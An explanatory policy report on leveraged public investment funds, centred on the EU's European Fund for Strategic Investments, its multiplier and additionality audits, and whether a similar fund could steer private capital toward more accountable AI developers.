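# Do leveraged public investment vehicles steer private AI capital?

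## What a leveraged public fund is and how the European Fund for Strategic Investments worked

A leveraged public fund puts a limited amount of public money at risk so that other investors will add a larger sum. The public money can be a loan or a shareholding, but it often takes the form of a guarantee, which is a promise to cover part of any losses. The best-documented example is the European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), also known as the Juncker Plan. The European Union ran it from 2015 to 2022 with its public bank, the European Investment Bank (EIB), and the EIB's subsidiary for small firms and venture capital, the European Investment Fund (EIF). The EIB Group, made up of these two institutions, reported that about €33 billion of public risk-taking had led to €503 billion of investment.

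A government could build a similar fund for artificial intelligence (AI). It might aim to increase total investment in AI, or to steer private money toward developers that accept verifiable obligations, such as publishing a safety framework or admitting independent evaluators. A fund could achieve one aim without the other.

### Why guarantee investments instead of making them

The usual argument for public support starts from market failure, in which private investors leave worthwhile projects unfunded even though each investor is acting sensibly. In the textbook case, a bank cannot easily tell sound small firms from weak ones, so it turns away some of both. Research is also underfunded, because competitors learn from the results and the investor who paid for the work gets only part of the benefit. The European Commission's *EFSI 2.0 ex-post evaluation* (2022) cites both problems, and adds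 that investors had trouble pricing some risks and that the 2008 financial crisis had left the private sector less able to bear risk.

A government could pay for the neglected projects out of its own budget, without a guarantee. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argued in *Juncker plan*, an assessment of the 2015 law, that a massive programme of public investment would have been the best response, because governments could borrow at historically low rates. Most member states did not want one, and the Commission, the EU's executive, had already allocated its seven-year budget up to 2020.

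The European Commission attributed the slump in investment more to an unwillingness to take risks than to a shortage of money. Its *An Investment Plan for Europe* (2014) put EU investment about 15% below its 2007 peak, while savings and financial liquidity were high. If investors have money but are reluctant to risk it, a public body may achieve more by taking on part of the risk than by lending its own money.

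A guarantee also lets the EU promise more money than it sets aside. Under an ordinary EU financial instrument, the Commission sets aside the full amount that it could lose. Under EFSI it set aside only part of that amount and carried the rest as a contingent liability, which it would have to pay only if losses exhausted the reserve. The reserve was 50% of the guarantee at first. Lawmakers cut the rate to 35% in 2017, so the EU budget put up €9.1 billion behind a guarantee of €26 billion (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). Money held in reserve could not be spent on other things, such as research grants. According to *The €315 billion Investment Plan for Europe* (Delivorias, 2014), the Commission planned to take the first €8 billion from the EU's infrastructure programme (€3.3 billion), its research programme (€2.7 billion) and unused room in the budget (€2 billion).

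### A first-loss guarantee in numbers

Under a first-loss guarantee from a public fund, the fund absorbs the first losses on a loan portfolio, up to a limit, before the bank loses anything. Suppose a bank holds €100 million of loans to small firms and a public fund guarantees the first €25 million of losses. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the fund pays all of it. If they fail to repay €40 million, the fund pays €25 million and the bank bears the other €15 million. The bank normally pays a fee for this cover.

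The bank might now lend more because it can accept borrowers it would otherwise have refused, since the guarantor takes losses first if they default, and because it needs less capital. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, to protect depositors from losses, and they require less when a reliable guarantor carries the risk. According to the European Investment Fund's *Synthetic securitisation*, an explainer of a related product, a bank typically holds €6 of capital for every €100 of small-firm loans. That falls to €2 once the EIF protects the middle slice of the portfolio's losses. At the original rate, the €4 this frees could support about €67 of further loans.

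The Spanish research foundation Funcas (2020) explains that the parts of a portfolio that absorb losses first account for most of the capital cost, so a guarantor who covers only those parts frees most of the capital held against the whole portfolio. This advantage depends on borrowers not all failing together, as many might in a deep recession.

The guarantee itself does not make the bank use the freed capital for new lending. The bank could pay that capital out to shareholders, or use the guarantee for loans it was going to make anyway. The EIF therefore asks the bank to prove that it has built a new portfolio of small-firm loans and to pass on part of its financial advantage. But banks make new loans every month even without guarantees, so this proof does not show that the guarantee caused the lending.

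### Additionality, deadweight and crowding out

To judge what public support caused, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the support. Additionality is the investment that takes place with the support minus the investment that would have taken place without it. If a fund backs projects worth €100 million, and €70 million of this would have gone ahead regardless, the additionality is €30 million. The support that went to the other €70 million is called deadweight. A project can also be partly additional, as when support lets a factory open two years earlier or at twice the scale. Official reports usually give "investment mobilised" instead, which in this example would be the full €100 million.

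Public money crowds in private money when it draws it into a project, and crowds it out when it replaces private money that was available. The two can look the same in a fund's accounts. For example, suppose a project needs €50 million and a bank is ready to lend all of it. A public lender offers €20 million on easier terms, the firm accepts, and the bank lends only €30 million. The accounts show €30 million of private money alongside €20 million of public money, which looks like crowding in, but the project is no bigger and the bank has lent it €20 million less than it would have otherwise. The bank may lend that €20 million to someone else, so the effect on the whole economy can differ from the effect on the project.

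All of these terms concern the total invested. Steering means changing which firms or projects receive private money, or how those firms behave. A guarantee open to every small firm might raise lending by a tenth without changing the mix of borrowers. An AI fund would steer investment without raising the total if it moved €10 billion from a developer with no published safety framework to one that reports its incidents and admits outside evaluators. Measuring steering therefore requires a separate estimate of who would have received the money without the public support, and on what terms.

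### How EFSI turned €33.5 billion into a target of €500 billion

Jean-Claude Juncker, the new President of the Commission, presented the plan in November 2014, and the law that created EFSI, *Regulation (EU) 2015/1017* (2015), followed in June 2015. Lawmakers expected €21 billion of public risk-taking to lead to €315 billion of investment within three years. In December 2017 they extended the fund and raised the target to €500 billion by the end of 2020. The EIB Group had until the end of 2020 to approve operations and until the end of 2022 to sign the contracts, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025).

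| € billion | 2015 plan | After the 2017 extension |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget guarantee | 16 | 26 |
| EIB's own contribution | 5 | 7.5 |
| Total public contribution | 21 | 33.5 |
| Expected EIB Group financing | about 61 | about 100 |
| Target for total investment | 315 | 500 |

Going from €33.5 billion to €500 billion requires a multiplier of about 15, which the planners got by multiplying 3 by 5. The internal multiplier of 3 is the EIB Group's financing per euro of public contribution. Because that contribution absorbs losses on the riskier operations, the Group can sell bonds to finance about three times the amount and still protect its top credit rating. The external multiplier of 5 is the total investment per euro of EIB Group financing. If the EIB holds a project's subordinated debt, which takes losses before the senior debt, private lenders can hold the safer senior debt. The European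 Commission estimated from its own and the EIB's experience that €1 of subordinated debt would bring total investment to €5.

The planners called the figure of 15 prudent and pointed to an estimated 18 for the EIB's capital increase of 2012. Others doubted it from the start. Analysts at Société Générale, whose paper Delivorias summarised, noted that a similar EU scheme for project bonds had achieved only 5 to 7. Researchers at Bruegel wondered whether protection worth a fifteenth of a project would attract new investors.

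The external multiplier compares a project's total cost with the EIB's financing, but it does not show whether other investors came because of the EIB. If the EIB lends €250 million towards a €500 million motorway, the multiplier is 2. If it lends €100 million and others supply the rest, the multiplier is 5. Bruegel noted in 2015 that the EIB usually financed between a third and a half of a project, and that the plan needed this share to fall to a fifth. The European Commission's 2014 plan, however, described €15 of investment "that would not have happened otherwise" for each euro of protection, which the multiplier cannot establish. The auditors later found that the reported €503 billion was overstated by 26% even as a count of investment, whatever its cause.

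An earlier audit, the European Court of Auditors' *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019), found that the EIB had taken on its extra risk mainly by making classic senior loans with longer maturities, lending without security where most other lenders had it, and dealing with riskier clients. This also departed from the model in which a junior public lender shields senior private ones. Lending without security does leave the other creditors better placed, though less clearly than taking the first losses would.

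Despite its name, EFSI was never a separate fund. Bruegel described it as a label for some of the EIB's new assets, and the World Bank's *Investment Plan for Europe* likened it to a capital increase for the EIB Group. Losses so far have been small. By the end of 2023, the EIB Group had called on €309 million, a little over 1% of the €26 billion guarantee. Some operations will run until 2080, so the total losses are not yet known.

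### Who approved the projects, and under what rules

EFSI had two windows. The EIB ran the infrastructure and innovation window, which financed projects from energy networks to corporate research, and the EIF ran a window for small and medium-sized firms. By the end of 2022 the EIB Group had signed €61 billion of financing in the infrastructure and innovation window and €27 billion in the small-firm window.

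A Steering Board set the fund's strategy and level of risk. The Commission appointed three of the board's members and the EIB one, and from 2017 the European Parliament added a non-voting expert. In the infrastructure and innovation window, an Investment Committee of eight independent experts and the fund's managing director decided by simple majority whether each EIB operation could use the EU guarantee. The experts could not take instructions from the EIB, the EU institutions or national governments. The EIB's governing bodies also had to approve each operation.

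In the small-firm window, public bodies were less directly involved in choosing which firms received support. The Steering Board and the managing director approved types of product after consulting the Investment Committee. The EIF then signed contracts with 728 financial intermediaries, the banks and investment funds that pass public support on, and these picked the firms. A government that wanted to steer money toward particular firms through such a structure would have to write its preferences into the terms of the product, because it would not take part in choosing the firms.

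Lawmakers included an additionality rule in Article 5 of the regulation. EFSI was to support operations that "address market failures or sub-optimal investment situations" and that the EIB, the EIF or existing EU instruments could not have carried out in the same period, or not to the same extent, without it. Because this second condition compares EFSI with other public money, a project that the EIB would have refused but a commercial bank would have financed could meet it, although lawmakers also wrote elsewhere in the regulation that EFSI should not crowd out private finance.

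Under the 2015 text, a project also counted as additional if its risk corresponded to the EIB's "special activities", the bank's term for loans with an expected loss above 2% and all equity investments. The EIB Group treated everything in the small-firm window as equivalent to special activities because it considered lending to small firms inherently risky. The European Court of Auditors found that special activities made up 98.5% of the EFSI portfolio by June 2018. High risk is some evidence that private lenders would hesitate, but plenty of private investors accept expected losses above 2% if the return is high enough.

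Lawmakers tightened the wording in 2017. In the amended *Regulation (EU) 2015/1017* (2015), special-activities risk became a "strong indication" of additionality rather than sufficient proof of it, and junior positions became a preferred form of support. In a recital that EU Monitor reproduces, they also wrote that the drive to reach the headline target should not take priority over additionality.

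EFSI's designers left largely open where the money should go. The fund followed demand and had no quotas for countries or sectors, because the Commission wanted projects chosen on their merits. The Steering Board set only indicative limits, including a 45% ceiling on the combined share of any three countries in the infrastructure and innovation window. Projects had to be viable and consistent with broad EU policy goals. The regulation's rules on conduct dealt mainly with fraud, money laundering, tax evasion and the disclosure of owners. By the European Commission's count, 33% of approved financing went to smaller companies, 27% to research, development and innovation, 15% to energy and 9% to digital projects, with the rest divided among transport, social infrastructure, the environment and the bioeconomy. The designers aimed chiefly to raise total investment, so EFSI's record is better evidence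 on whether a fund can do that than on whether it can steer investment.

InvestEU succeeded EFSI for 2021 to 2027 and also uses an EU budget guarantee to attract other investors. The plan in November 2020 was for a guarantee of €26.2 billion, which was expected to generate up to about €370 billion of investment (*InvestEU figures*, 2020).

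## The main answers and the reasons given for them

The people who ran EFSI, audited it or criticised it disagree about what a leveraged fund can do. Its managers say public risk-taking draws in private money that would otherwise stay out. Critics at Bruegel and elsewhere think much of the support goes to projects that would have gone ahead without it. Some campaigners and academics object to the aim itself. They care less about the total invested than about governments attaching conditions to public money or taking a share of ownership in return for it. Another argument is that laws, public purchasing or public ownership might influence frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, more than a fund could. Some of EFSI's critics hold two or three of these views at once.

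### Public risk-taking draws in private money

Like the Commission, EFSI's managing director, Wilhelm Molterer, blamed weak investment on cautious lenders that could not bear much risk. "When EFSI started, the problem was not liquidity," the former Austrian finance minister said in *The European Fund for Strategic Investments: The Legacy* (2020), the EIB's collection of interviews with the people who ran the fund. He compared the guarantee to insurance.

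The EIB was one of the cautious lenders. Molterer said that before EFSI the bank had offered little risk-sharing and no venture debt, which is finance for fast-growing firms that falls between a loan and a shareholding. With a guarantee from the EU budget, the bank could offer both. Three out of four private-sector clients under EFSI were new to the EIB Group, which Molterer took as a sign that the guarantee was working. But commercial banks may have been willing to lend to some of these clients anyway.

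Supporters also believe that an EIB loan reassures other investors. Companies worried at first that an EFSI-backed loan would mark them as risky, but according to Molterer, markets came to see them as innovative within months. One likely reason is that the EIB examines a project closely before lending, and other lenders can rely on that work. If so, a modest public loan can attract investors who receive no guarantee. An AI fund might work the same way. If it checked a developer's security and testing before investing, its decision would give other investors information they could not easily get themselves. That information is more useful if the fund is known to turn applicants down. EFSI's Investment Committee did refuse some requests, but it kept the refusals confidential to protect the projects.

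In a summary of its final evaluation, which PubAffairs Bruxelles republished, the European Commission concedes that some projects could have gone ahead without EFSI, but on a smaller scale and more slowly. Supporters consider the lost time a serious drawback. Gordon Bajnai, who was Hungary's prime minister during the financial crisis and later joined the Investment Committee, said that in a crisis fast money is "worth three times as much as money given later on". In June 2020 the EIB used the EFSI guarantee to provide BioNTech with €100 million for its COVID-19 vaccine programme.

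EFSI's managers were determined to keep politicians out of decisions about individual projects. Molterer recalled that when a member of the European Parliament asked for political control, the EIB and the Commission replied, "If you want to kill this instrument, make it political." He accepted that lawmakers could set broad goals, but thought professionals should make every choice below that level. Partway through the fund's life, lawmakers required 40% of the infrastructure and innovation window to support climate action, and he expected the fund to meet that target. This approach leaves room for limited steering. A legislature could require, for example, that half of an AI portfolio go to developers that meet a published safety standard, and let bankers pick the developers.

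Members of the Investment Committee described additionality as a matter of judgement. Fabio Pammolli, an economist at the Politecnico di Milano, thought that no algorithm could replace discussion among experts, and that the committee had seldom approved a project that did not need the support. Manfred Schepers, who had worked in development banking, was less sure. He called it "very much a grey area" whether private investors could have handled a project, because the answer depends on the price of the capital. Thierry Deau, who runs the infrastructure investor Meridiam, recalled that EIB staff at first treated any project that fitted the regulation as additional. By his account, the committee took about a year and a half to agree on what to look for.

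The managers' view has shaped the EU's plans for its next budget. The European Commission (2025) has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034 that would use guarantees, among other tools, to crowd in public and private investment. The European Policy Centre (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommended a €300 billion fund of this kind, modelled on InvestEU.

### Much of the support pays for what would happen anyway

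Bruegel economists Grégory Claeys and Alvaro Leandro set out an early version of the opposing case in *Assessing the Juncker Plan after one year* (2016). They argued that the EIB and the Commission, the two institutions behind the plan, could both gain by putting the EFSI label on projects that the EIB would have financed anyway. The EIB would get extra protection on its own lending, and the Commission would get closer to the €315 billion it had promised. This could happen without bad faith, because a bank with a new guarantee will naturally look first at the projects it is already considering.

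Claeys and Leandro traced the multiplier of 15 to Juncker's promise in July 2014 to raise investment by €300 billion over three years. With so little public money available, the planners needed a high multiplier to reach that sum.

A volume target can also push officials toward safe projects. A motorway with a public sponsor usually has finished plans and willing lenders, so an official with three years to reach a total can count it quickly. A new kind of factory may take years to negotiate and may then fail. EFSI was under this pressure in its first year, when the EIB Group approved €11.2 billion of financing but the plan needed about €20 billion a year. Molterer, by contrast, said the target "really pushed everybody into making it happen". Staff under pressure may both work harder and choose easier projects.

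As evidence, Claeys and Leandro compared project descriptions and found that most EFSI projects closely resembled earlier EIB ones. They acknowledged that similar projects can carry different risks, and that the EIB said its EFSI loans were riskier, but the bank had published too little for outsiders to check. Because the EU had taken the guarantee's reserve mainly from its research and transport budgets, they put the burden of proof on the Commission and the EIB. Molterer's team replied that some reviewers had judged the fund too early, while its portfolio was still small, and from 2018 it published more of the reasoning behind each approval.

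Claeys and Leandro wanted to redesign the fund, not close it. In their sample, the EIB paid 27.7% of the cost of EFSI projects and 48% of the cost of similar projects outside EFSI. In Bruegel's *The Juncker plan needs to be turned on its head* (2016), they argued that the EIB should instead put more money into risky projects and take the first losses, because private investors need protection there, and reduce its share of safe projects that private lenders would gladly finance.

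Suppose, for example, that the EIB lends €40 billion to safe projects, covering 48% of their cost, and €10 billion to risky ones, covering 27.7%. This supports about €119 billion of investment. If the EIB instead covered 20% of the cost of the safe projects and 50% of the cost of the risky ones, the same €50 billion would support €220 billion. The multiplier on the risky projects would fall from 3.6 to 2, so a fund like EFSI would appear less effective even though the bank as a whole supported more investment. The larger total depends on private lenders funding the rest of the safe projects. Claeys and Leandro worried that, with interest rates so low, the EIB's large share was keeping those lenders out.

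Counter Balance, a coalition of campaign groups that monitors public banks, was harsher. *What's new in the investment plan for Europe*, its review of the plan's first year, found that large corporations that had already done business with the EIB were taking most of the support. When the review was published, the coalition's director, Xavier Sol, described the plan as largely "a window-dressing and public relations exercise". This finding and Molterer's figure of three new clients in four can both be true, because he was counting clients and Counter Balance was looking at where the support went. A fund can have many small new clients and still give most of its money to a few large old ones.

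The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, takes a position between the managers and these critics. Its 2019 audit found EFSI "effective in raising finance to support substantial additional investment", a line quoted in the EIB's book. Its 2025 audit again found that EFSI had contributed substantially to closing the investment gap, but concluded that the EIB Group and the Commission had not sufficiently demonstrated additionality. These findings are consistent, because a lack of proof that the fund caused an investment does not prove that the investment would have happened without it.

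### Public money should carry conditions or ownership rights

Even if every euro of investment were additional, some critics would still object to how governments use these funds. Counter Balance's *Industry Support at All Costs* (February 2026) found that InvestEU had lacked policy direction from the start. Counter Balance argued that loose definitions of additionality had let companies with ample money of their own use public guarantees without showing any benefit to society or the environment. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, makes a similar point about "derisking", the use of public money to make private investments safer. In *Derisking Europe* (2026), it says that derisking "reallocates investment risk from private actors to the public" and does not necessarily add any productive capacity.

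Daniela Gabor, an economist who studies the links between states and finance, gave this criticism a theory. *The (European) derisking state* (Gabor 2023) describes a state that pursues public goals by "tinkering with risk/returns on private investments". For example, a government that wants more wind farms offers private investors guarantees or guaranteed prices instead of building the farms itself. If investors find the return too low, the government has to improve the offer. The government chooses the goal, but investors decide which wind farms get built and at what cost to the public.

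Gabor and Braun (2025), in *Green macrofinancial regimes*, distinguish derisking from discipline. A government that derisks offers rewards, or "carrots", and a firm that dislikes the attached conditions can decline the reward, while a government that imposes discipline can penalise firms that fail to perform. Their example of discipline is the fast-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, whose governments monitored the companies receiving state support, partly through control of credit, and punished those that missed their targets. Gabor and Braun write about climate policy, where they class the EU as a case of weak derisking, and they admit that discipline is politically difficult everywhere. Discipline is also hard to distinguish from conditions attached to rewards. In 2023 Gabor described the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, as disciplining private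 capital, but in 2025 she and Braun listed its subsidies among the carrots.

The political economists Wigger and Lavery (2026), in *InvestEU*, trace the same problem to how the programme selects projects. Banks and investment funds screen the projects and then negotiate how much of the risk the EU will cover, before the committee that approves the guarantee is involved. A representative of the finance industry told them, "We are not intermediaries…we are the end recipients." Wigger and Lavery conclude that the programme puts attracting capital ahead of directing it. Molterer would describe much the same arrangement as leaving the choice to professionals.

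Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, economists at University College London and Harvard, are more hopeful about conditions. Their *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023) defines conditionality as a bargain in which a firm receives a public benefit and in return changes its behaviour in ways the benefit alone would not encourage. An export subsidy that raises exports is not conditional in this sense, because the firm is only doing what the subsidy pays for, but it would be if the firm also had to train its workers. Similarly, a guarantee that led an AI developer to buy more chips would become conditional if it also required the developer to admit outside evaluators.

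A government designing such a bargain has to settle four matters, according to Mazzucato and Rodrik:

- which behaviour it wants to change, such as the firm's prices, the direction of its work, or what it does with its profits
- whether the conditions are the same for every firm or open to negotiation
- how the public and the firm share losses and gains
- how anyone will measure and check compliance

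The argument for ownership rights is based on the third of these. Mazzucato and Rodrik think that when the public covers losses on investments that fail, it should also consider taking a share of those that succeed. Suppose a fund guarantees loans of €10 million to each of ten young AI companies. Four fail and cost the fund €40 million, while one grows to be worth €2 billion. A plain guarantee earns the fund only its fees, but a 3% stake in the successful company would be worth €60 million. Shares can also carry votes, which would give the fund some say in how the company behaves.

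Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that long lists of requirements can stifle innovation. They want governments to set a clear goal and let firms decide how to reach it, as the US government did with the Moon landing. Officials also need to know an industry well enough to write sensible conditions and be independent enough to enforce them. Vishnu Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard, contrasts Israel with Italy in a review of the 2026 journal version of the paper. In Israel, companies repay research support through royalties once they are profitable, so the state shares the risk with them. In Italy, political favouritism and in some cases organised crime compromised a programme of regional subsidies that had looked sound on paper.

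Several groups apply this reasoning to AI. The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) calls for companies that receive public funding or public resources such as land, water and energy to meet conditions on accountability, climate and labour, which trade unions and affected communities would help write. Open Future (2026), a European think tank on digital policy, argued in a June report that governments now make many of the decisions that shape AI through funding programmes and partnerships, which the public can scrutinise less easily than legislation. Its research director, Zuzanna Warso, wrote in Tech Policy Press that announcements of large public investments signal "an alignment of public strategy with private interest". Warso regards making such decisions visible as the first step toward accountability.

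The think tank Open Future also disputes the idea that a fund can be neutral about where money goes. The EU plans to support AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, by promising to buy part of their computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this assumes European AI will need computing on that scale, and that by building ahead of demand the EU is "actively steering European AI development in that direction". On this argument EFSI steered investment too, toward whatever projects came from firms with finished plans and good banking contacts.

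### Other tools would do more for frontier AI

The case against using a fund for frontier developers has no single author, but it starts from Gabor and Braun's remark that firms can opt out of burdensome conditions. A company that can raise billions of dollars privately loses little by refusing a guarantee that comes with safety obligations. The developers most likely to accept are those that already meet the obligations and those that are short of money. The fund could therefore fill its portfolio with compliant companies without changing how any company behaves.

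The amounts involved strengthen the point. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024. EFSI's EU guarantee of €26 billion, spread over several years, equals about a quarter of that one year's investment. With leverage, the guarantee helped the EIB Group provide about €100 billion of financing, but this larger sum influences only developers who want to borrow it.

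A law, by contrast, applies to companies that would never approach a public fund. A legislature can require every developer above a certain size to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and can fine those that do not. A fund has no comparable penalty for a company that has taken no money from it. But legislation can take years to pass and often sets a minimum standard, whereas a fund could in principle reward developers for going well beyond it.

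Governments could also use procurement, buying AI services only from developers that accept independent evaluation. Their influence over a developer would depend on how much of its revenue comes from public customers. Mazzucato's *Policy with a Purpose* (IMF, 2024) puts public procurement worldwide at about $13 trillion a year. It presents both procurement and public finance as powerful levers, so its argument supports using procurement alongside a fund rather than instead of one.

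Governments could also own computing capacity and let only developers that meet their terms use it. This would appeal most to universities and smaller companies, because the largest developers have their own access to chips. Many people favour public computing for other reasons, but no prominent author seems to have compared it with a leveraged fund as a way of making developers safer.

US Senator Bernie Sanders argued in the *New York Times* in June 2026 that the US government should own half of the major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Quartz reported that the Trump administration was discussing a different plan, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested in 2025. Under it, AI companies would donate shares to a public fund that pays its returns to citizens.

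Sanders's main concern is that AI will leave many people permanently poor. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?*, ScienceMon (2026) pointed out that his essay hardly addresses safety. Michael Dickens replied that public ownership would weaken a company's incentive to race, presumably because its private owners would keep less of the reward for winning. He also thought that citizens with a financial stake in AI might become less critical of it. The effect on safety would depend heavily on whether the public shares carried votes, because a government could order a company to delay a release if it held half the votes but not if it held only a right to dividends.

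### Has anyone proposed a leveraged fund for safer AI developers?

No government or researcher appears to have published a proposal for a leveraged fund reserved for safer or more accountable AI developers, though several plans come close in some respects.

The nearest official plan is InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The project page for Open Future's *Steering AI Investment* gives the headline figure as €200 billion, including €50 billion that InvestAI itself was to mobilise. The European Commission (2025) described a layered fund with shares of different risk and return, in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other partners, as in a leveraged fund. The Commission said the plan would serve the development of "trustworthy AI", but presented it mainly as a way to give companies of every size access to computing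 power. Being trustworthy in a general sense is also much less demanding than passing an independent evaluation. When the EU later invited bids to build the AI gigafactories, it offered to buy computing time instead.

Public investors have already put money into AI companies on a smaller scale. From 2020 to 2024, the European Investment Fund's €150 million *AI Co-Investment Facility* let the European Investment Bank invest alongside private investors on market terms. Its stated aims included supporting "excellence and trust in AI". The European Investment Fund also helped finance the first funding round of the French model developer Mistral AI through Headline, a venture capital firm, which chose the company. A report published by the European Commission has since recommended an AI section within a planned Scaleup Europe Fund to finance larger companies and make Europe more competitive.

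*Independent AGI Safety Companies* puts safety first but does not use leverage. It calls for governments to fund independent companies that would build safeguards for highly capable AI, including sandboxes (isolated environments for running a system) and tripwires (which detect dangerous behaviour). It does so because much safety work takes place inside the companies racing to build the technology, which have a conflict of interest. Because the public money would go directly to new organisations, the proposal would not change how existing developers behave unless they adopted the safeguards.

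A leveraged public fund that steers private AI capital would need InvestAI's financial structure, obligations that someone outside the company can check, and a rule for taking the money back from a developer that breaks those obligations.

### What the disagreement turns on

The positions differ on four questions. One is how much investment EFSI actually mobilised. Molterer's claim that €1 of guarantee produces €15 of investment depends on the official count, and if that count is badly inflated, his claim fails regardless of what caused the investment. Another is how much of that investment would have happened without the fund, on which the fund's managers disagree with Claeys and Leandro. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because the Commission accepts that part of the investment would have gone ahead in a smaller or slower form.

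For AI, the answer depends largely on whether developers lack capital. If they do, a guarantee is valuable to them, and a government can attach conditions to it. If private investors already offer them as much as they can use, the fund can add little investment, and developers have little reason to accept its conditions.

The remaining question is whether conditions bind, meaning that they change what a firm does and that the public body would really withdraw its money if the firm stopped complying. Mazzucato and Rodrik think that well-designed conditions can bind where officials are capable and independent. Gabor and Braun expect firms to evade or refuse conditions unless the state can also penalise them.

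## How much investment did the fund bring about? The audits of the multiplier

The EIB Group reported that EFSI had mobilised €503 billion of investment by the end of 2022, just above the €500 billion target. In 2019 and again in 2025, the European Court of Auditors examined how the Group calculated such totals, and both times found that it had counted too much investment. The auditors could establish which investment belonged in the total, but they had much less evidence of how much of it EFSI had caused.

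### How the EIB Group counted investment

For a project in the infrastructure and innovation window, the EIB reported the entire cost eligible for EFSI support as investment mobilised, even if its own loan was small and other investors had already promised the rest. The European Court of Auditors noted in 2019 that the bank made this estimate during appraisal, before it had approved any money. The bank was supposed to replace the estimate with actual amounts when the project was complete, which could be years later.

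The EIB calculated the multiplier by dividing the eligible cost by the public contribution. In its 2025 audit, the European Court of Auditors listed the results by product type. By the end of 2022, each euro of guarantee behind the EIB's standard loans supported €4 of lending, and these loans covered about a third of the eligible costs. At those rates, a €10 million guarantee supports a €40 million loan to a project with almost €119 million in eligible costs, which gives a multiplier of nearly 12.

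The European Investment Fund could not add up project costs in this way, because banks and investment funds would choose the firms later, so it used fixed ratios. For a guarantee on small-firm loans, it multiplied the largest portfolio the bank could build under the contract by 1.4. For an equity fund, which buys shares in companies, it multiplied the fund's size by 2.5. A venture capital fund that planned to raise €100 million thus counted as €250 million of investment before it had chosen any companies. The ratios presumably allow for money that the firms and other investors will add.

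Older EU programmes used a narrower measure, the leverage effect, which leaves out the final recipient's own contribution. Suppose €100,000 of public money lets a bank lend €1 million to a firm, and the firm adds €400,000 of its own. The leverage is 10 and the multiplier is 14 for the same loan. Anyone who compared EFSI's multiplier with an older programme's leverage would overrate EFSI.

The method also treats projects that EFSI made possible the same as projects that it only enlarged. The European Court of Auditors illustrated this with a €15,000 investment backed by an EFSI guarantee. If the firm would have invested nothing without the guarantee, EFSI brought about the full €15,000. If the firm would have gone ahead with a €10,000 project anyway, EFSI brought about €5,000. The EIB Group's method counts €15,000 in both cases.

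The Commission told the auditors that neither the EFSI law nor the method contains a concept of partly mobilised investment. The EIB concedes in its description of the method that EFSI's causal role "cannot be conclusively proven".

The total also depended on whether the Group counted projects when it approved them or when it signed them. In June 2018, just before the original deadline, it reported €299 billion for approved operations and €236 billion for signed ones, against a target of €315 billion. The Commission and the EIB used the figure for approvals. Approved financing then rose from €59.3 billion on 30 June to €65.5 billion on 17 July, and the Commission declared that EFSI had mobilised €334.8 billion. The increase may reflect the timing of board meetings as much as pressure to reach the target.

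Two years later, the European Commission's *Investment Plan for Europe exceeds €500 billion investment target ahead of time* (2020) announced €514 billion of "additional investment". The Group later put the total for signed operations at €503 billion. At the end of 2023, it lowered this to €495 billion, below EFSI's €500 billion target, because clients had cancelled some financing or used less than their contracts allowed.

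### Where the count went wrong in individual cases

For its 2019 audit, the European Court of Auditors reviewed 15 of the 124 infrastructure and innovation operations that the EIB had signed by the end of 2016. Some of the multipliers were several times too high.

One operation involved a fund of funds, which invests in other investment funds instead of directly in companies. A national promotional bank (a state-owned development bank) had set it up with €1.2 billion before EFSI existed, and raised this to €1.5 billion in 2015 after talks with the EIB. The EIB agreed to invest €125 million of EFSI-backed money if its partner matched the sum. The EIB took on risk in eight of the 23 growth funds in the portfolio, but it counted the estimated value of all 23, about €3.8 billion, and reported a multiplier of 30. The auditors counted only the eight, which reduced the investment to €1 billion and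 the multiplier to 8.

The EIB and the EIF had also agreed to put €40 million and €29 million directly into two of the funds that the fund of funds supported. The Group reported these two investments and the one in the fund of funds separately. They totalled €194 million, and the Group credited them with bringing about €4.9 billion of investment. The auditors removed the overlap, which left €1 billion and cut the average multiplier from 25 to 5. The EIB and the EIF replied that they had corrected the figures as soon as they identified the overlap. In 2018 the Group also revised its counting rules, so that when EFSI supports the same investment twice, only the extra investment should count the second time.

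Another project, in infrastructure, had a reported multiplier of 53. The EIB first approved a loan for about 29% of the eligible cost but had cut this to about 9% by the time it signed the contract. Institutional investors already in the project made up the difference and ended up covering about 80%. The EIB reported the whole eligible cost as investment mobilised, including money the project had secured before the bank became involved.

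Cutting the loan raised the multiplier to 53. It would have been about 16 if the EIB had lent the original 29% on the same guarantee terms. The EIB explained that it could lend less because private investors had come in, and that those investors could not have closed the gap without the EIB. That may be so, but the multiplier would have been the same if the investors had wanted a larger share all along and the EIB had made room for them.

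These cases come from a small sample of early operations, so they are evidence of what the counting rules allowed, but not of how often it happened.

### The €131 billion correction

For its 2025 audit of the whole fund, the European Court of Auditors examined the EIB Group's investment data for all 1,531 operations signed by the end of 2022. It checked 20 of them in detail, the ten with the highest multipliers and the ten with the lowest. The auditors worked out the main corrections from the Group's records for entire categories of operations, rather than scaling up from these 20, which were too extreme to represent the portfolio. They concluded that the €503 billion was too high by €131 billion, or 26%.

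| Reason for the correction | € billion |
|---|---|
| Banks and funds had not yet passed the money on to firms | 77.4 |
| The investment belonged to other EU programmes | 46.1 |
| The EIB had cancelled part of its financing | 7.4 |
| Finished projects were larger than the EIB had recorded | −2.2 |
| The EIF used out-of-date figures for some loan portfolios | 2.0 |
| **Total overstatement** | **130.7** |

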